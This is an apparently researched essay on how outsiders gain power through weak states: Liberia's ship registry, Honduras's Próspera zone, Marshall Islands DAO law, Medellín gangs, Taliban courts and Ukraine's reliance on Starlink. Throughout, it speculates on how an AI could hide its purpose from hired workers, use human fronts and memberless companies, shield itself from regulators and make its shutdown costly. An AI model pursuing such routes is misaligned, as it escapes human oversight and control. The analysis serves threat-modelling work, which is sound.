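An AI that hired strangers online would also have trouble trusting them. AI companies tend to keep confidential work off open platforms and give it to firms that train and supervise a known team. Malagasy workers who updated maps for military use, for example, worked for such firms. An AI could hide its purpose by giving each worker a small piece of the job, but it would still have to check the results, and anyone it approached with an obviously criminal offer might go to the police, as thousands of Ukrainians did.

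An AI that hired Venezuelans would also have to pay them. Scale struggled to get money into Venezuela and at one point switched from PayPal to AirTM, a digital wallet that handled bolívares better. Workers then had to find brokers or use the black market to turn their earnings into cash. Payment companies could therefore cut off an employer they recognised as dangerous, though some Venezuelans already use cryptocurrency. A broader ban on payments would take away many families' main income, much as cutting the power to the scam compounds also cut it to homes and clinics.

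Venezuelan workers also set up groups on Telegram, WhatsApp and Facebook to explain tasks and share tips. Fuentes belonged to one whose members shared links to tasks so that everyone could claim them, which Appen had not intended, and kept a list of clients to avoid. Employers can punish such cooperation. When North African workers organised against pay cuts, Scale threatened to ban anyone who took part in "revolutions and protests". Still, a group that shares information about hundreds of clients might notice a strange one before any government ministry did, though its members could act on their suspicions only if they could afford to lose the income.

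## State powers for sale in Liberia and Honduras

Guarded land and cheap labour don't give an outsider legal standing, but a recognised government can provide that too. Sovereign prerogatives are powers that belong only to states, and some states rent them out.

Ship registration is the oldest large market of this kind. Every ship on the high seas needs a nationality, and the country whose flag it flies sets most of the rules on its crew, safety and taxes. Several Caribbean states sell citizenship, which comes with a passport that other countries accept. Tuvalu, a Pacific country of about 10,000 people, earns money from its internet domain, .tv, which video companies like. A state can also write company law to suit foreigners, or let an investor make the rules on a piece of land.

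A government needs very little capacity to sell any of these powers. Buyers pay because other countries honour what it signs, and those countries may keep doing so long after the government has lost control of its own roads.

### Liberia's flag

Liberia created its ship registry in 1948, mainly so that US shipowners could avoid US tax and the US wage and labour rules for crews, according to Frontline World. The country was at peace then, so war did not cause the sale. Americans have run the registry for most of its history, in recent decades from offices in Virginia, and a shipowner can join it without dealing with anyone in Liberia.

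That distance protected the business when civil war broke out in 1989. Charles Taylor's rebels held most of the countryside for much of the first war, but they could not sell flags because foreign ports recognised only the government in Monrovia, the capital. According to a 2011 column in World Defense Review, which cited *The Economist*, the registry provided up to 90% of government revenue during the worst of the war. The share was so high partly because the government had almost no other income.

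Taylor became president in 1997 and gained access to the registry's revenue. In 2000 a new US company, the Liberian International Ship and Corporate Registry (LISCR), took over the registry. UN investigators found that LISCR had made four payments that year to accounts outside the government. Two of them, totalling $925,000, went through San Air General Trading in the United Arab Emirates, as FreightWaves' *U.N. Report Says Liberia Used Register Earnings to Buy Arms* reported. A British minister, quoted in Hansard (2002), summarised the finding as a diversion of registry revenue to buy arms in breach of UN sanctions. The investigators believed the weapons helped fuel the civil war in neighbouring Sierra Leone, according to Global Policy Forum.

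LISCR's chief executive, Yoram Cohen, said that the Liberian government had "requested and required" the payments and that the company stopped when it became uncomfortable. He also said that it had never knowingly paid an arms dealer and that due diligence on the payments was not its job, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *LIBERIA*. The previous manager, International Registries, had accused LISCR in a New York lawsuit of helping to fund the Sierra Leonean rebels, as The Perspective's *UN Investigates Maritime Funds* recounts. International Registries was not a neutral source, because it had just lost the contract to LISCR, but the UN panel's findings pointed to the same conclusion.

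LISCR then began sending the money to Liberia's Bureau of Maritime Affairs, which the investigators did not trust either. In 2003 the company asked the UN to audit the government's use of the money. A later UN panel had by then confused LISCR with the bureau and had to correct its report, according to Marine Link's *LISCR Calls for UN Audit* (2003).

Outsiders traced the diversion within about a year but left the registry open. The UN panel remained concerned in 2002 but did not recommend sanctions on the registry. More than 1,700 ships flew the Liberian flag at the time, and the registry paid about $18 million a year into the budget, or a little over $10,000 a ship. An international transport union campaigned against the flag, yet registered tonnage grew substantially under LISCR, according to The Maritime Executive's *Corrupt Liberian Government was Nightmare for Commercial Shipping Interests*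 (2004). By the mid-2020s Liberia had overtaken Panama as the world's largest flag by tonnage, with around 5,000 ships.

Liberia managed to replace the company that ran the registry, which is some evidence that such arrangements can be undone. But no Liberian government has closed the registry, and during the war none could have afforded to. The company, International Registries, already ran a second flag, that of the Marshall Islands, and built it into one of the three largest in the world, which shows that an outsider with two host states can survive losing one.

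### Why weak governments sell

The political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguishes several kinds of sovereignty. In the 1990s Liberia kept its international legal sovereignty, meaning other states recognised it, but had little domestic sovereignty, or actual control of its territory. A third kind, Westphalian sovereignty, is the exclusion of outsiders from a country's own government. In *Sharing Sovereignty* (2004), Krasner argued that a recognised government can use its legal standing to sign away some of its Westphalian sovereignty, and that some badly governed states should do so, for example by letting foreigners help control their oil revenue indefinitely. Such an arrangement is legitimate because the government agreed to it, whereas the UN administrations of Kosovo and East Timor drew their authority from the Security Council.

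Krasner had well-meaning outsiders in mind, but a president can sign the same kind of agreement with others. A president who may lose office within the year has good reason to sign, because he collects the fees and leaves the obligations to his successors.

In *Contracting States* (2009), Alexander Cooley and Hendrik Spruyt give a reason to worry less about these deals, which they treat as incomplete contracts. The parties cannot foresee everything, so they have to renegotiate, and bargaining power tends to shift towards whoever holds the rights the contract left out, usually the host state. For example, France kept military bases and oil interests in Algeria after independence in 1962, but by 1971 Algeria had taken majority control of the French oil companies' operations there.

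Investors know about cases like Algeria, and they ask for promises that the next government cannot cancel. A weak state may have to promise more than a strong one, because investors don't trust its courts or expect its laws to last. Honduras made far-reaching promises of this kind.

### The Honduran zones

In 2009 the Honduran army removed the president, Manuel Zelaya. Two years later Congress passed a law for special zones with their own rules. The American economist Paul Romer had inspired the law with his proposal for "charter cities", in which a poor country would let better institutions from outside run a thinly populated area.

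The Supreme Court struck the law down in October 2012. In December Congress dismissed four of the judges, and in January 2013 it amended the constitution to allow a very similar scheme. PeaceLink's *Torna l'offensiva per privatizzare intere porzioni del Paese*, an activist account, calls the dismissals a technical coup. The new zones were called ZEDEs, from the Spanish for "employment and economic development zones", and the reshaped court upheld them in 2014.

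ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025) describes the powers available to a ZEDE. ICSID is the World Bank body that hosts arbitration between states and foreign investors. A ZEDE had administrative autonomy, but national law still applied to defence, foreign relations, elections, passports and the administration of justice. The best-known zone, Próspera, on the island of Roatán, interpreted this autonomy broadly. Its charter provided for low taxes, a private arbitration centre as the default court, and police, prosecutors, prisons and intelligence services under the zone's exclusive control.

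Próspera's founders planned to earn money by developing land and by charging residents a fee for government, which they called "governance-as-a-service". Their company raised more than $166 million, according to Honduras Próspera Inc.'s *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), the investors' main legal submission. Its backers included the Silicon Valley investors Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Sam Altman. At its height, the zone had about 600 registered companies and 3,500 jobs, according to the chief executive in El Heraldo's *Zede en Honduras*.

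### Promises that outlived the law

In November 2021 Hondurans elected Xiomara Castro, Zelaya's wife, who had promised to abolish the zones. Congress repealed the ZEDE law in April 2022. A second measure, to remove the zones from the constitution, needed another two-thirds vote in the next session and never took effect.

Ordinarily a repeal would have settled the matter. Próspera's investors argue that it did not, because of several layers of protection:

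- The ZEDE law itself provided that, if Congress repealed it, investors with a stability agreement would keep their rights for at least ten more years.
- Próspera had signed such an agreement in March 2021, eight months before the election. It runs until January 2064 or until ten years after a repeal, whichever comes first, so on its own terms it would end in April 2032.
- Honduras had also signed an investment treaty with Kuwait that, according to the investors, guarantees the ZEDE rules for 50 years. Its trade agreement with the United States, known as CAFTA-DR, has a most-favoured-nation clause, which entitles US investors to treatment as good as investors from other countries get. The investors say this clause gives them the Kuwaiti guarantee.
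- CAFTA-DR lets investors take a dispute to international arbitrators, so Honduran judges do not have the last word.

Honduras denies that the stability agreement binds it. The official who signed opposite the company was Próspera's own technical secretary. A national committee had appointed him, but PeaceLink describes the committee's members as loyalists of Juan Orlando Hernández, the president who had pushed the zones through.

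The investors filed their claim in December 2022 without first going to a Honduran court. Honduras objected that a declaration it had made when it joined ICSID in 1988 required investors to use its courts first. The declaration appeared in a Honduran decree, between the last article of the convention and the signatures. The tribunal found no evidence that Honduras had ever notified ICSID of it, and rejected the objection in February 2025.

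Honduras also withdrew from ICSID, effective August 2024, but pending cases continued and investors registered another in 2025, according to La Prensa's *Conciliación, una opción para Honduras ante las demandas millonarias en el Ciadi*.

The investors originally claimed $10.7 billion, according to Mealey's *ICSID Tribunal Rejects Honduras' Objection To Island City Investors' $10B Claim* (2025). la diaria's *Próspera* put this at about 40% of Honduras's annual output, but it was nearer a third of the country's 2022 GDP of about $32 billion. Many accounts still repeat the original claim, but in October 2025 the investors asked for much less. They now want their rights back or, failing that, $1.63 billion, which is still about ten times the money they say they raised. They calculated this by estimating that their business would have been worth $1.69 billion without the repeal and subtracting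 the roughly $64 million they think it is worth now.

A government facing a treaty claim of this kind can still close a zone. Under CAFTA-DR, if the arbitrators order a state to return property, the state may pay damages instead. Honduras can therefore end Próspera if it is willing to pay, but it will not know the amount until the tribunal rules. A poor country may see little difference between this and having no choice, and the prospect of a large bill could deter a cautious government from acting at all.

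### The case for each side

The investors say they came because Honduran officials courted Próspera's founder, Erick Brimen, in 2016 with promises of legal stability. They argue that without that stability, nobody would have put long-term money into a country known for corruption and violence. They say that 40% of Crawfish Rock, the village next to the zone, depends on Próspera, which brought it running water and English classes. They also report that the zone's first technical secretary resigned after an assassination attempt. If a new president can cancel such promises without compensation, the next investor will stay away or demand even more.

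Critics reply that the government had no right to make these promises. PeaceLink notes that Congress had to remove judges before it could pass the law, and that residents of Crawfish Rock protested in 2020 that nobody had properly consulted them. A US court later convicted Hernández of drug trafficking and sentenced him to 45 years in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in December 2025. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) reports that groups opposed to investor arbitration say it puts foreign capital ahead of Hondurans' rights and control of their own territory.

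Both sides have a point. The investors relied on a law that the country's highest court had upheld, and voters had no say in a guarantee meant to last for decades. Juan Carlos Barrientos, a Honduran constitutional lawyer who defends the later ruling against the zones, told El Heraldo that the investors still have grounds for a claim because the law was in force when they invested. He added that they must prove their losses and that nobody has expropriated their property.

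### A zone without a law

In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional. The judges were unanimous, but they voted only eight to seven to make the ruling retroactive, according to El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras*. The retroactive ruling meant that, on paper, the zones had never existed.

Próspera's companies kept operating without the legal regime that had attracted them, and in September 2026 the zone appointed its own civil prosecutor. Honduras's attorney general, Dagoberto Aspra, objected that the appointment had no basis in Honduran law (Lopez 2026, *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE*). On 21 September his office filed a criminal complaint against two people linked to Próspera, alleging treason and usurpation of public functions.

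The next day the company, which is not a party to that complaint, proposed talks. It promised to attract more than $1 billion in investment if the government let it operate, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*. Aspra said he would listen but had to enforce the court's ruling.

Nasry Asfura, a conservative from Hernández's party, won the presidency at the end of 2025 with Trump's support, and he took Honduras back into ICSID in August 2026. The arbitration continues. In ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), the tribunal refused Honduras's request to hear its remaining objections to jurisdiction separately because they were too entangled with the main dispute, as Mealey's *Honduras' Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026) explains.

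More than four years after the repeal, a hostile president, Congress and the Supreme Court had all failed to remove the zone. Honduras could have sent in the police, and the investors say officers did once force their way onto the property. But the investors concede in their submission that the government did not make Próspera close. The government may have held back because it feared a larger bill, because it wanted to keep the zone's jobs, or because it was disorganised.

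An AI developer in such a zone could use the same protections to resist inspection. If a regulator tried to shut down its data centre, the developer could threaten a legal claim that would cost the state more than the regulator's annual budget. This could happen even if the developer meant no harm and neither it nor the government knew that the system was misaligned.

### Companies run by software

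In each of these cases, people held the rights. An AI system cannot register a ship or sue Honduras in its own name, because no country treats software as a legal person. But it might be able to act through a company if the law allowed the company to do whatever the software decided.

The Marshall Islands, a Pacific state of about 40,000 people that already sells ship registrations, has come close to offering this. Winston & Strawn's *A New Frontier for DAOs* (2022) reports that in February 2022 it amended its non-profit law and became the first country to recognise decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) as legal entities. A DAO is a group that pools money and makes decisions through programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single person controls.

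Later that year, the Marshall Islands' *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act 2022* let DAOs register as limited liability companies. The founders must state whether members or an algorithm will manage the company, and they may reduce or eliminate the managers' duty to act in the members' interests, according to Blockworks' *The Marshall Islands Wants Money-making DAOs To Call It Home*. The company can own property, sign contracts and open bank accounts, according to Mondaq's *Exploring the Marshall Islands DAO LLC*.

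As in Liberia, a private firm handles much of the registration work. The Marshall Islands government gave the process to MIDAO, co-founded by former chief secretary Bobby Muller, according to Island Times' *MIDAO awarded facilitation of DAO registry process by Government of Marshall Islands*. The small state therefore relies on a firm that earns fees from new registrations to notice suspicious ones.

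Under the law, these companies still involve people, since they have members. In 2023, the Republic of the Marshall Islands amended the act to apply ordinary company law to them wherever it does not conflict with the act. The amendment also created the role of "representative agent" and left its definition to regulations.

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, described a more radical route in 2015. A person sets up an ordinary US limited liability company and signs an operating agreement that requires the company to follow a particular program's decisions. The person then resigns, leaving the company with no members. The standard US model law dissolves a company that has had no members for 90 days, but Bayern argued that founders could get around such rules, for instance by having two companies own each other.

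Other lawyers doubt that a judge would accept this. Lynn LoPucki, who took the idea seriously, argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that it would be difficult to ban, because states and countries compete for company registrations and a founder can choose the most permissive one. A weak country short of revenue is an obvious candidate, but LoPucki's account also includes rich American states.

### When other countries refuse

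The buyer of a flag or a company charter needs other countries to recognize it, and they can refuse to. In 2000, Tonga opened a ship registry run from the Greek port of Piraeus. It closed the registry within a few years, after European port inspectors moved to blacklist its flag. The European Union ended visa-free travel for citizens of Vanuatu because of the country's passport sales. That decision made the passports worth much less.

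Courts can also disregard an organization's legal form, or its lack of one. Ooki DAO ran a trading platform without registering as a company anywhere. A US regulator still sued it, delivering the papers through the help chat on its website, and in 2023 a federal judge ordered it to pay about $644,000 and shut the site down. Registering in the Marshall Islands might not have helped, since a judge who thinks a company is a sham can look for the people behind it.

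The threat of refusal works less well against a large target. Liberia's ship registry kept operating after it was proved that its fees had paid for illegal arms, and turning away its 1,700 merchant ships would have hurt the ports that did it. A single company run by an AI would have no such protection. Banks in most countries must also find out which people own or control a corporate customer, so a company with no human owner or controller would struggle to open an account. It could hold cryptocurrency without anyone's permission, but it would need a bank or a willing intermediary to buy land or rent a large data centre.

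For now, an AI would probably do better to rely on the human allies Karnofsky describes. It could pay someone to set up an ordinary company in Delaware or London and sign whatever it asked. A bank would then have a real person's name and passport on file, and less reason to investigate further.

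## Gang and rebel government in Medellín and Afghanistan

An outsider with no legal standing can also govern people. Gangs in many Latin American cities fine residents for fighting and make debtors pay, and the Taliban ran courts in rural Afghanistan for years before they took Kabul in 2021. Researchers call this criminal governance when gangs do it and rebel governance when insurgents do. These groups use violence and break the law, yet many people choose to bring them their disputes. An AI that settled disputes where no court would hear them might win acceptance in the same way.

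### Why armed groups govern

The usual explanation is that armed groups govern where the state does not. People need someone to stop thieves and enforce agreements, and if the state does neither, they will pay whoever does. Lessing writes in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that criminal groups at a minimum impose rules, and often settle disputes, enforce property rights and even provide welfare. *Varieties of Criminal Governance in Latin American Democracies* reports that some also set curfews and buy votes.

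A group also needs a reason to stay in one place. *Gang rule* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) cites research on eastern Congo, where roving warlords settled down and began to provide security and justice if there was a valuable mine they could easily tax. Taxing a village every year pays better than robbing it once, and an orderly village has more to tax. Rebels also have a political motive, because people who rely on rebel courts need the government less.

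*Criminal Governance in Latin America* (Uribe, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 77 to 101 million people in 18 countries live with criminal governance. The figures come from the 2020 wave of Latinobarómetro, which surveyed 1,000 to 1,200 people in each country. Interviewers asked whether there were gangs or other organised criminals where the respondent lived. Those who said yes chose from a list of things these groups might do, and anyone who chose controlling robberies or imposing order counted as living with criminal governance. These respondents made up 14% of the total, and between 5% and 26% in each country.

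The question covered "your municipality or neighborhood", so some people may have answered for their whole city, which would inflate the total. Uribe and colleagues think an undercount is more likely, partly because interviewers had trouble entering gang-controlled areas. In a 2023 Colombian survey that covered only the respondent's own neighbourhood, 15% reported similar activities, compared with 9% of Colombians in Latinobarómetro.

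The survey also does not fit well with the idea that gangs fill a vacuum. Among people with gangs nearby, those who said the gangs kept order had more confidence in the government, found local officials more responsive and were less likely to call the police corrupt. The survey was taken at one point in time, so it cannot show why. Growing neighbourhoods might attract both better policing and better-organised gangs, for example. The best evidence on causes comes from Medellín.

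### The combos of Medellín

Medellín, Colombia's second-largest city, has a professional bureaucracy, ample tax revenue and about as many police officers per resident as Los Angeles. It also has more than 350 street gangs, called combos, and almost every low- and middle-income neighbourhood has one. A typical combo has 15 to 40 salaried members, controls a few blocks and makes most of its money from selling drugs.

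Blattman and colleagues interviewed 140 members of 79 criminal groups and, in 2019, surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses. They asked how often the state and the local gang, or combo, intervened in 17 kinds of problem, from noisy neighbours to robberies. On a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always), the state averaged 0.41 and the combos 0.34. But in 31% of neighbourhoods, residents rated the combo as more responsive than the state.

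Many combos charge a weekly security fee, which residents call a *vacuna*, or vaccine. The median payment is about $1 for a household and $2 for a business. Only 27% of businesses said the fee was too high, while 54% said the same of the city's taxes, which cost them about twice as much. But about half of respondents said that refusing to pay the fee would lead to threats or assault.

Residents trusted the combos much less than the state (average scores of 0.36 and 0.57), but found them easier to contact and quicker to respond. City offices close in the evenings and on Colombia's many holidays, whereas the combos are always there. Only 46% of respondents agreed that their neighbourhood would be better off without its combo, and some of the others feared what would follow if it left.

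### More police and more gang rule

Several gang leaders told the researchers that they governed mainly to protect their drug sales rather than to collect fees. Police visits scare off customers and can lead to seizures, and the police have less reason to visit a quiet street. The leaders also believed that grateful neighbours would hide them and refuse to inform on them. On this account, a gang has more reason to govern when the police are close.

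Blattman and colleagues built a model of this. In its simplest form, the gang supplies an amount *g* of order, the state supplies *s*, and the gang keeps a share *g*/(*g* + *s*) of its potential drug profits. Suppose *g* is 3 and *s* is 1. The gang keeps 75% of the profits, and supplying one more unit of order would raise that to 80%, a gain of five percentage points. If the state doubles its supply to 2, the gang keeps 60%, but one more unit would raise that to 67%, a gain of almost seven points, so the stronger state has given the gang more reason to govern.

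State presence can also weaken gang rule, because people who can call the police will pay less for a gang's protection. The gang governs more only if the drug profits at stake outweigh the lost fees. Once the state supplies more order than the gang does, further state presence reduces what the gang gains from each extra unit of order it provides. That may be why combos rarely govern in rich neighbourhoods, even though selling drugs there would be profitable.

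Researchers could test the idea because in 1987 Medellín divided its six districts into 16, each with its own police jurisdiction and offices for settling disputes. The new borders separated neighbours who had depended on the same police station, and some then had to rely on one much further away. Over the following decades the city expanded these services. Police numbers rose from 1.4 to 3.6 per 1,000 residents, and the city security department's annual spending rose from about $2 to more than $50 per resident.

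The researchers compared about 570 pairs of nearby blocks across the new borders. Being 400 metres closer to the state's offices, the median change, was associated with 24% more governance by the combo. State governance was 11% higher, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The combos responded most strongly in places well suited to drug markets and hardly at all in places far from them.

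The gang leaders seem to have been wrong that governing wins loyalty. Residents closer to the state saw the combo govern more but did not trust it more, and near drug markets they thought worse of both the combo and the state. Nobody recorded which blocks had gangs in 1987, so the study's results depend on the assumption that the city did not draw the new borders around gang territory.

Blattman and colleagues suggest that gang rule may be worst in "semi-strong" states, which can threaten a gang's profits but cannot get rid of the gang. Gaps in state services are still part of the explanation, since combos are better than the state at collecting debts, which officials seldom help with. But adding police does not necessarily push a gang out. Rural rebels may respond differently, since other studies found that military action and government services did displace insurgents in villages, perhaps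 because the insurgents depended less on local profits.

This complicates the claim about weak states. An outsider with something to hide has the most reason to make itself useful where someone might investigate it. The influence-seeking AI systems Christiano describes behave well for a similar reason, so they would have less reason to do so in a state too weak to threaten them.

### Better city services

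Medellín also tried to win residents over without the police. Blattman, Duncan and colleagues (*State-Building in the City*, 2026) worked with the mayor's office to select 80 areas of up to ten blocks, with 1,000 to 3,000 residents each. They chose 40 at random to receive far more attention from the city from April 2018 to December 2019.

Each of the 40 areas got a full-time liaison, who passed on complaints, organised events and put people in touch with the offices that settle disputes. Normally the city had one liaison for about 540 blocks. The programme also included two meetings a year with officials and police, a weekend street festival where city agencies explained their services, and a task force to deal with problems residents raised. It cost about $27,500 per area.

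On average, residents barely noticed the programme, and it had no significant effect on how much they trusted the state, how fair they thought it was or how satisfied they were with it. Their opinion of the combo did not change either, nor did the amount of order it provided.

Where the state had already been relatively strong, its legitimacy rose by about 10%, and reported crime and emergency calls about disorder both fell by at least 40%. Where the gang had been stronger, crime did not fall and opinions of the state may have worsened slightly.

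The most likely reason is that the city did not do what it had promised in those areas. Liaisons there reported broken promises twice as often. One liaison in the programme gathered more than 60 residents for a meeting with officials, and nobody from the city came. This difference between areas is less certain than the average result, because it comes from comparing two groups of only 40 areas each. It also disappeared when the researchers sorted the areas by how visible police and city staff had been at the start.

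Two-thirds of the liaisons reported no interference from the combo, and most of the rest said it only watched them. That is consistent with the effect of the 1987 borders if gangs worry about police but not social workers, although 20 months may have been too short to provoke a reaction.

A government that wants to replace a popular outsider by offering better services may therefore succeed first where it least needs to. It could also make matters worse by promising services it can't provide.

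### Taliban courts

The Afghan government's courts were easy to compete with. A Gallup poll from around 2014 found that just 25% of Afghans had confidence in the judicial system, according to *Taliban Justice Gains Favor as Official Afghan Courts Fail*. In *Explaining varieties of corruption in the Afghan Justice Sector*, Singh (2015) found from 70 interviews in Kabul that low pay led to bribery and that criminals and politicians interfered with judges. Swenson, in *Why U.S. Efforts to Promote the Rule of Law in Afghanistan Failed*, writes that state courts sought money rather than justice.

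A survey by the watchdog Integrity Watch Afghanistan estimated that Afghans paid around $1 billion in bribes to officials of all kinds in a year. *Taleban Justice "Fairer" Than State Courts* cites this figure and reports that the head of the appeals court in Balkh province dismissed claims of corruption as propaganda. He also said the Taliban's rulings were illegal because the law required a case to go through three courts.

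People who wanted a quick decision saw those three courts as a drawback. The Taliban sent mobile courts to villages outside their control in some areas. In the southern borderlands they held hearings two days a week and required plaintiffs to bring evidence and witnesses. A government judge complained in Newsweek Pakistan's *The Ruling Class* that Afghans wanted a verdict within weeks, while his courts needed time to study each case. He also admitted that corruption was endemic in the official system.

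Some Afghans could compare the two systems directly. Abdul Rahim, a farmer in Badghis province whose land lay on both sides of the front line, told The National (*Afghans flock to Taliban courts seeking swift justice*) that going to the Taliban avoided the government's lengthy procedures. Taliban courts may also have saved people bribes, but the Taliban took 10% of Rahim's produce, while he paid the government no tax.

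The Taliban's other advantage was enforcement. Gulf News' *Taliban justice gains favour as official Afghan courts fail* describes a landowner, Khan, who rented a house on the edge of Kandahar to a man named Aywaz. Aywaz soon claimed the land and said he would never leave. The two men gave up on the government's courts and went to tribal elders, who agreed that Khan owned the property. Aywaz ignored them. Khan then turned to the Taliban, who had a reputation for enforcing rulings immediately and often brutally.

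Afghan customary law relies on mediation and arbitration and gives elders no power to force anyone to comply, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Afghan Customary Law and Its Relationship to Formal Judicial Institutions*. *Rebel rule of law*, a study of western and north-western Afghanistan based on dozens of interviews with Taliban and with civilians who used their courts, found that the Taliban used the courts to displace both state and customary justice. The courts helped the Taliban consolidate territory and make civilians follow their rules.

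*Courting Civilians during Conflict* measures the political effect of Taliban courts by comparing districts over time as their exposure to the courts changed. The courts reduced support for the government, increased support for the Taliban and were associated with more attacks. The paper suggests the courts might have made the rebellion seem more legitimate, helped the Taliban coerce people, or given some civilians a stake in Taliban rule. A family that won its land in a Taliban court, for instance, might lose it if the government returned.

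Some people who used the Taliban's courts had little choice. Belquis Ahmadi, a USIP expert, said in DW's *Why many Afghans distrust their judicial system* that people turned to these courts less because of corruption than because the Taliban controlled more of the country than the government did. One Afghan told Newsweek Pakistan that people like him supported the courts but did not want to live under Taliban rule.

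### When civilians resist

The political scientist Ana Arjona studied how communities dealt with armed groups during Colombia's civil war. Her book *Rebelocracy* (2016) distinguishes three outcomes. Under "disorder", an armed group follows no settled rules for how it treats civilians. Under "aliocracy", it limits itself to security and taxes. Under "rebelocracy", it also intervenes in other parts of life, such as family quarrels, local politics and how people behave in public.

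Arjona explains the difference by how long the group expects to stay and by the quality of the community's existing institutions, especially for settling disputes. A group that expects to hold a place for years benefits from rules that both sides can rely on, but one that is fighting a rival for control, or cannot discipline its own members, is more likely to take what it can. If residents consider their institutions fair and effective, they have something to defend and are better able to organise, so the armed group may settle for limited rule to avoid a confrontation. If local institutions are poor, many residents will welcome a new authority that works.

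People may object to a particular tax or punishment imposed by an armed group almost anywhere, but Arjona expects them to reject the group's rule as a whole mainly where they have good institutions of their own.

The Afghan evidence only partly fits. Many Afghans respected their elders' rulings, but Taliban courts displaced customary justice anyway. Decades of war may have left the elders too weak to organise resistance, or respect may not be enough when only one side has guns.

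Institutions also do not necessarily improve when an armed group leaves. *Peace Dividends* (2023) studied places where the FARC, Colombia's largest rebel group, had been active. The state's capacity and presence there did not improve after the FARC's ceasefire, on measures including tax revenue per person and local governments' compliance with national rules. The peace negotiators had stressed that the state needed to establish itself in those places before other criminals did.

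### What an AI would need from armed people

Software could match much of what drew Afghans to Taliban courts. It could read every document in a land case within minutes, charge almost nothing and hear cases on public holidays. Bribing the software would be pointless, though the people running it might take bribes. Surveys that Abungu and colleagues cite found relatively high trust in AI in several developing countries, but people might use the software even without much trust in it. People in Medellín trust the combos less than the state, but call on them because the combos respond.

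However, an AI judge would have the same problem as the elders in Kandahar, who ruled that Khan owned the house but could not make Aywaz leave.

Some rulings can be enforced without force. An AI that ran a payment network like Somalia's EVC Plus could deduct a fine from someone's balance or close the account. Even gangs rely partly on exclusion. In Medellín, people who did not expect violence for refusing to pay the *vacuna* said the combo would stop protecting them. Exclusion works if the person needs the service and money can settle the dispute. It won't remove a tenant who refuses to leave or protect a woman from a violent husband.

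In cases like these, an AI would need human partners to find the losing party and make him comply. It would also need people to inspect disputed boundaries, question witnesses who have no phone, and keep police and rival gangs away from the equipment.

Those partners would keep most of the leverage. They could ignore a ruling against a friend, sell verdicts in the AI's name or pocket the fees. They could also stop using the AI, because a gang could manage without it. Where a combo charges security fees, Blattman and colleagues estimate that collecting them and providing the services takes up 10% to 20% of its staff. Even in a combo of 40, that is at most eight people, and an AI could do only the listening and deciding part of their work.

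The AI would be stronger if it served many gangs at once. In Medellín, 17 to 19 larger criminal groups, called *razones*, supply the combos with drugs and help them agree on prices and limit conflicts with their neighbours. If an AI took over that coordination for all 350 combos, it would be hard for any one of them to leave on its own. However, the *razones* can withhold drugs and send fighters, while an AI would have to get both the drugs and the fighters from somebody else.

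An AI's past rulings might protect it better than its partners would. If it had settled thousands of land claims, the winners would have reason to oppose its removal, whatever they thought of the AI. A government could reduce that opposition by promising, before it switched the AI off, to honour most of the rulings. It would need its own copy of the records and officials able to hear appeals from people who had lost their claims.

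## Ukraine's reliance on SpaceX, Palantir and Google

The companies that now support much of Ukraine's war effort came at its government's request, unlike Medellín's combos and the Taliban, which forced their way into people's lives. After Russia invaded in 2022, Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, asked Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, to switch on Starlink over Ukraine and send terminals. The first shipment arrived within six days, according to tportal's *Postaje li Ukrajina previše ovisna o Musku?* The European Union will not launch the first satellites of its own planned network, IRIS², until 2029.

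Ukraine might eventually have built such systems itself. Information technology is its largest service export, and its ministries kept working through the invasion. It adopted outside systems because it needed them immediately. Its experience therefore mainly tests whether a capable government under attack can adopt an outside system and remain free to remove it.

### Starlink at the front

Starlink users connect through a terminal, an antenna about the size of a book that exchanges signals with satellites in low orbit. Ukraine has tens of thousands of terminals along the front, according to ot.gr's *Starlink* (2026). Soldiers attach them to supply drones, ground robots and some attack drones so that remote operators can watch live video and steer. Headquarters and field units use them to talk to each other. Schools, hospitals and the railways also use Starlink to stay online during power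 cuts.

Several parties pay for Ukraine's Starlink service. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said in March 2025 that his country was paying about $50 million a year. Ukraine gets access to Starshield, SpaceX's version for government and military use, through a contract with the United States. Delo.ua's *Выйти из орбиты Маска* reports that the contract ends in mid-2027 and that its price is not public. Ukraine therefore needs the continuing consent of both SpaceX and the US government to keep its most important military link.

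### Interruptions from 2022 to 2025

Accounts of what happened in 2022 differ. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a senior SpaceX engineer to cut Starlink coverage of part of the Kherson region in September 2022, during a Ukrainian counter-offensive. Engineers deactivated at least a hundred terminals, according to Brovko, who summarised the report for the Ukrainian outlet Babel. Drones and artillery lost their connections, which disrupted a plan to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav, though Ukraine later retook the town. Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon and got few explanations, according to the reprint in Daily Asian Age (2025). Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and SpaceX called the report inaccurate, according to Particle.news' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*.

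A separate story concerns Crimea in the same month. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote in 2023 that Musk had ordered engineers to disable coverage there. Musk replied that there had been no coverage to disable and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to turn it on, and Isaacson accepted the correction. Refusing a new service is milder than withdrawing an existing one in the middle of a battle, but either way, Ukraine's army could not use the network in Crimea without Musk's agreement.

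In early 2025 the United States paused weapons deliveries and intelligence sharing, and reports circulated that Ukraine might lose Starlink unless it signed an agreement on its minerals. Musk denied it and wrote that he would "never do such a thing or use it as a bargaining chip". An intelligence chief near the frontline city of Pokrovsk expected "some kind of catastrophe" if Starlink were shut off, according to Kyiv Independent's *China is more likely than the EU to replace Starlink*. A foreign ministry specialist thought a shutdown was unlikely because it would be bad for business.

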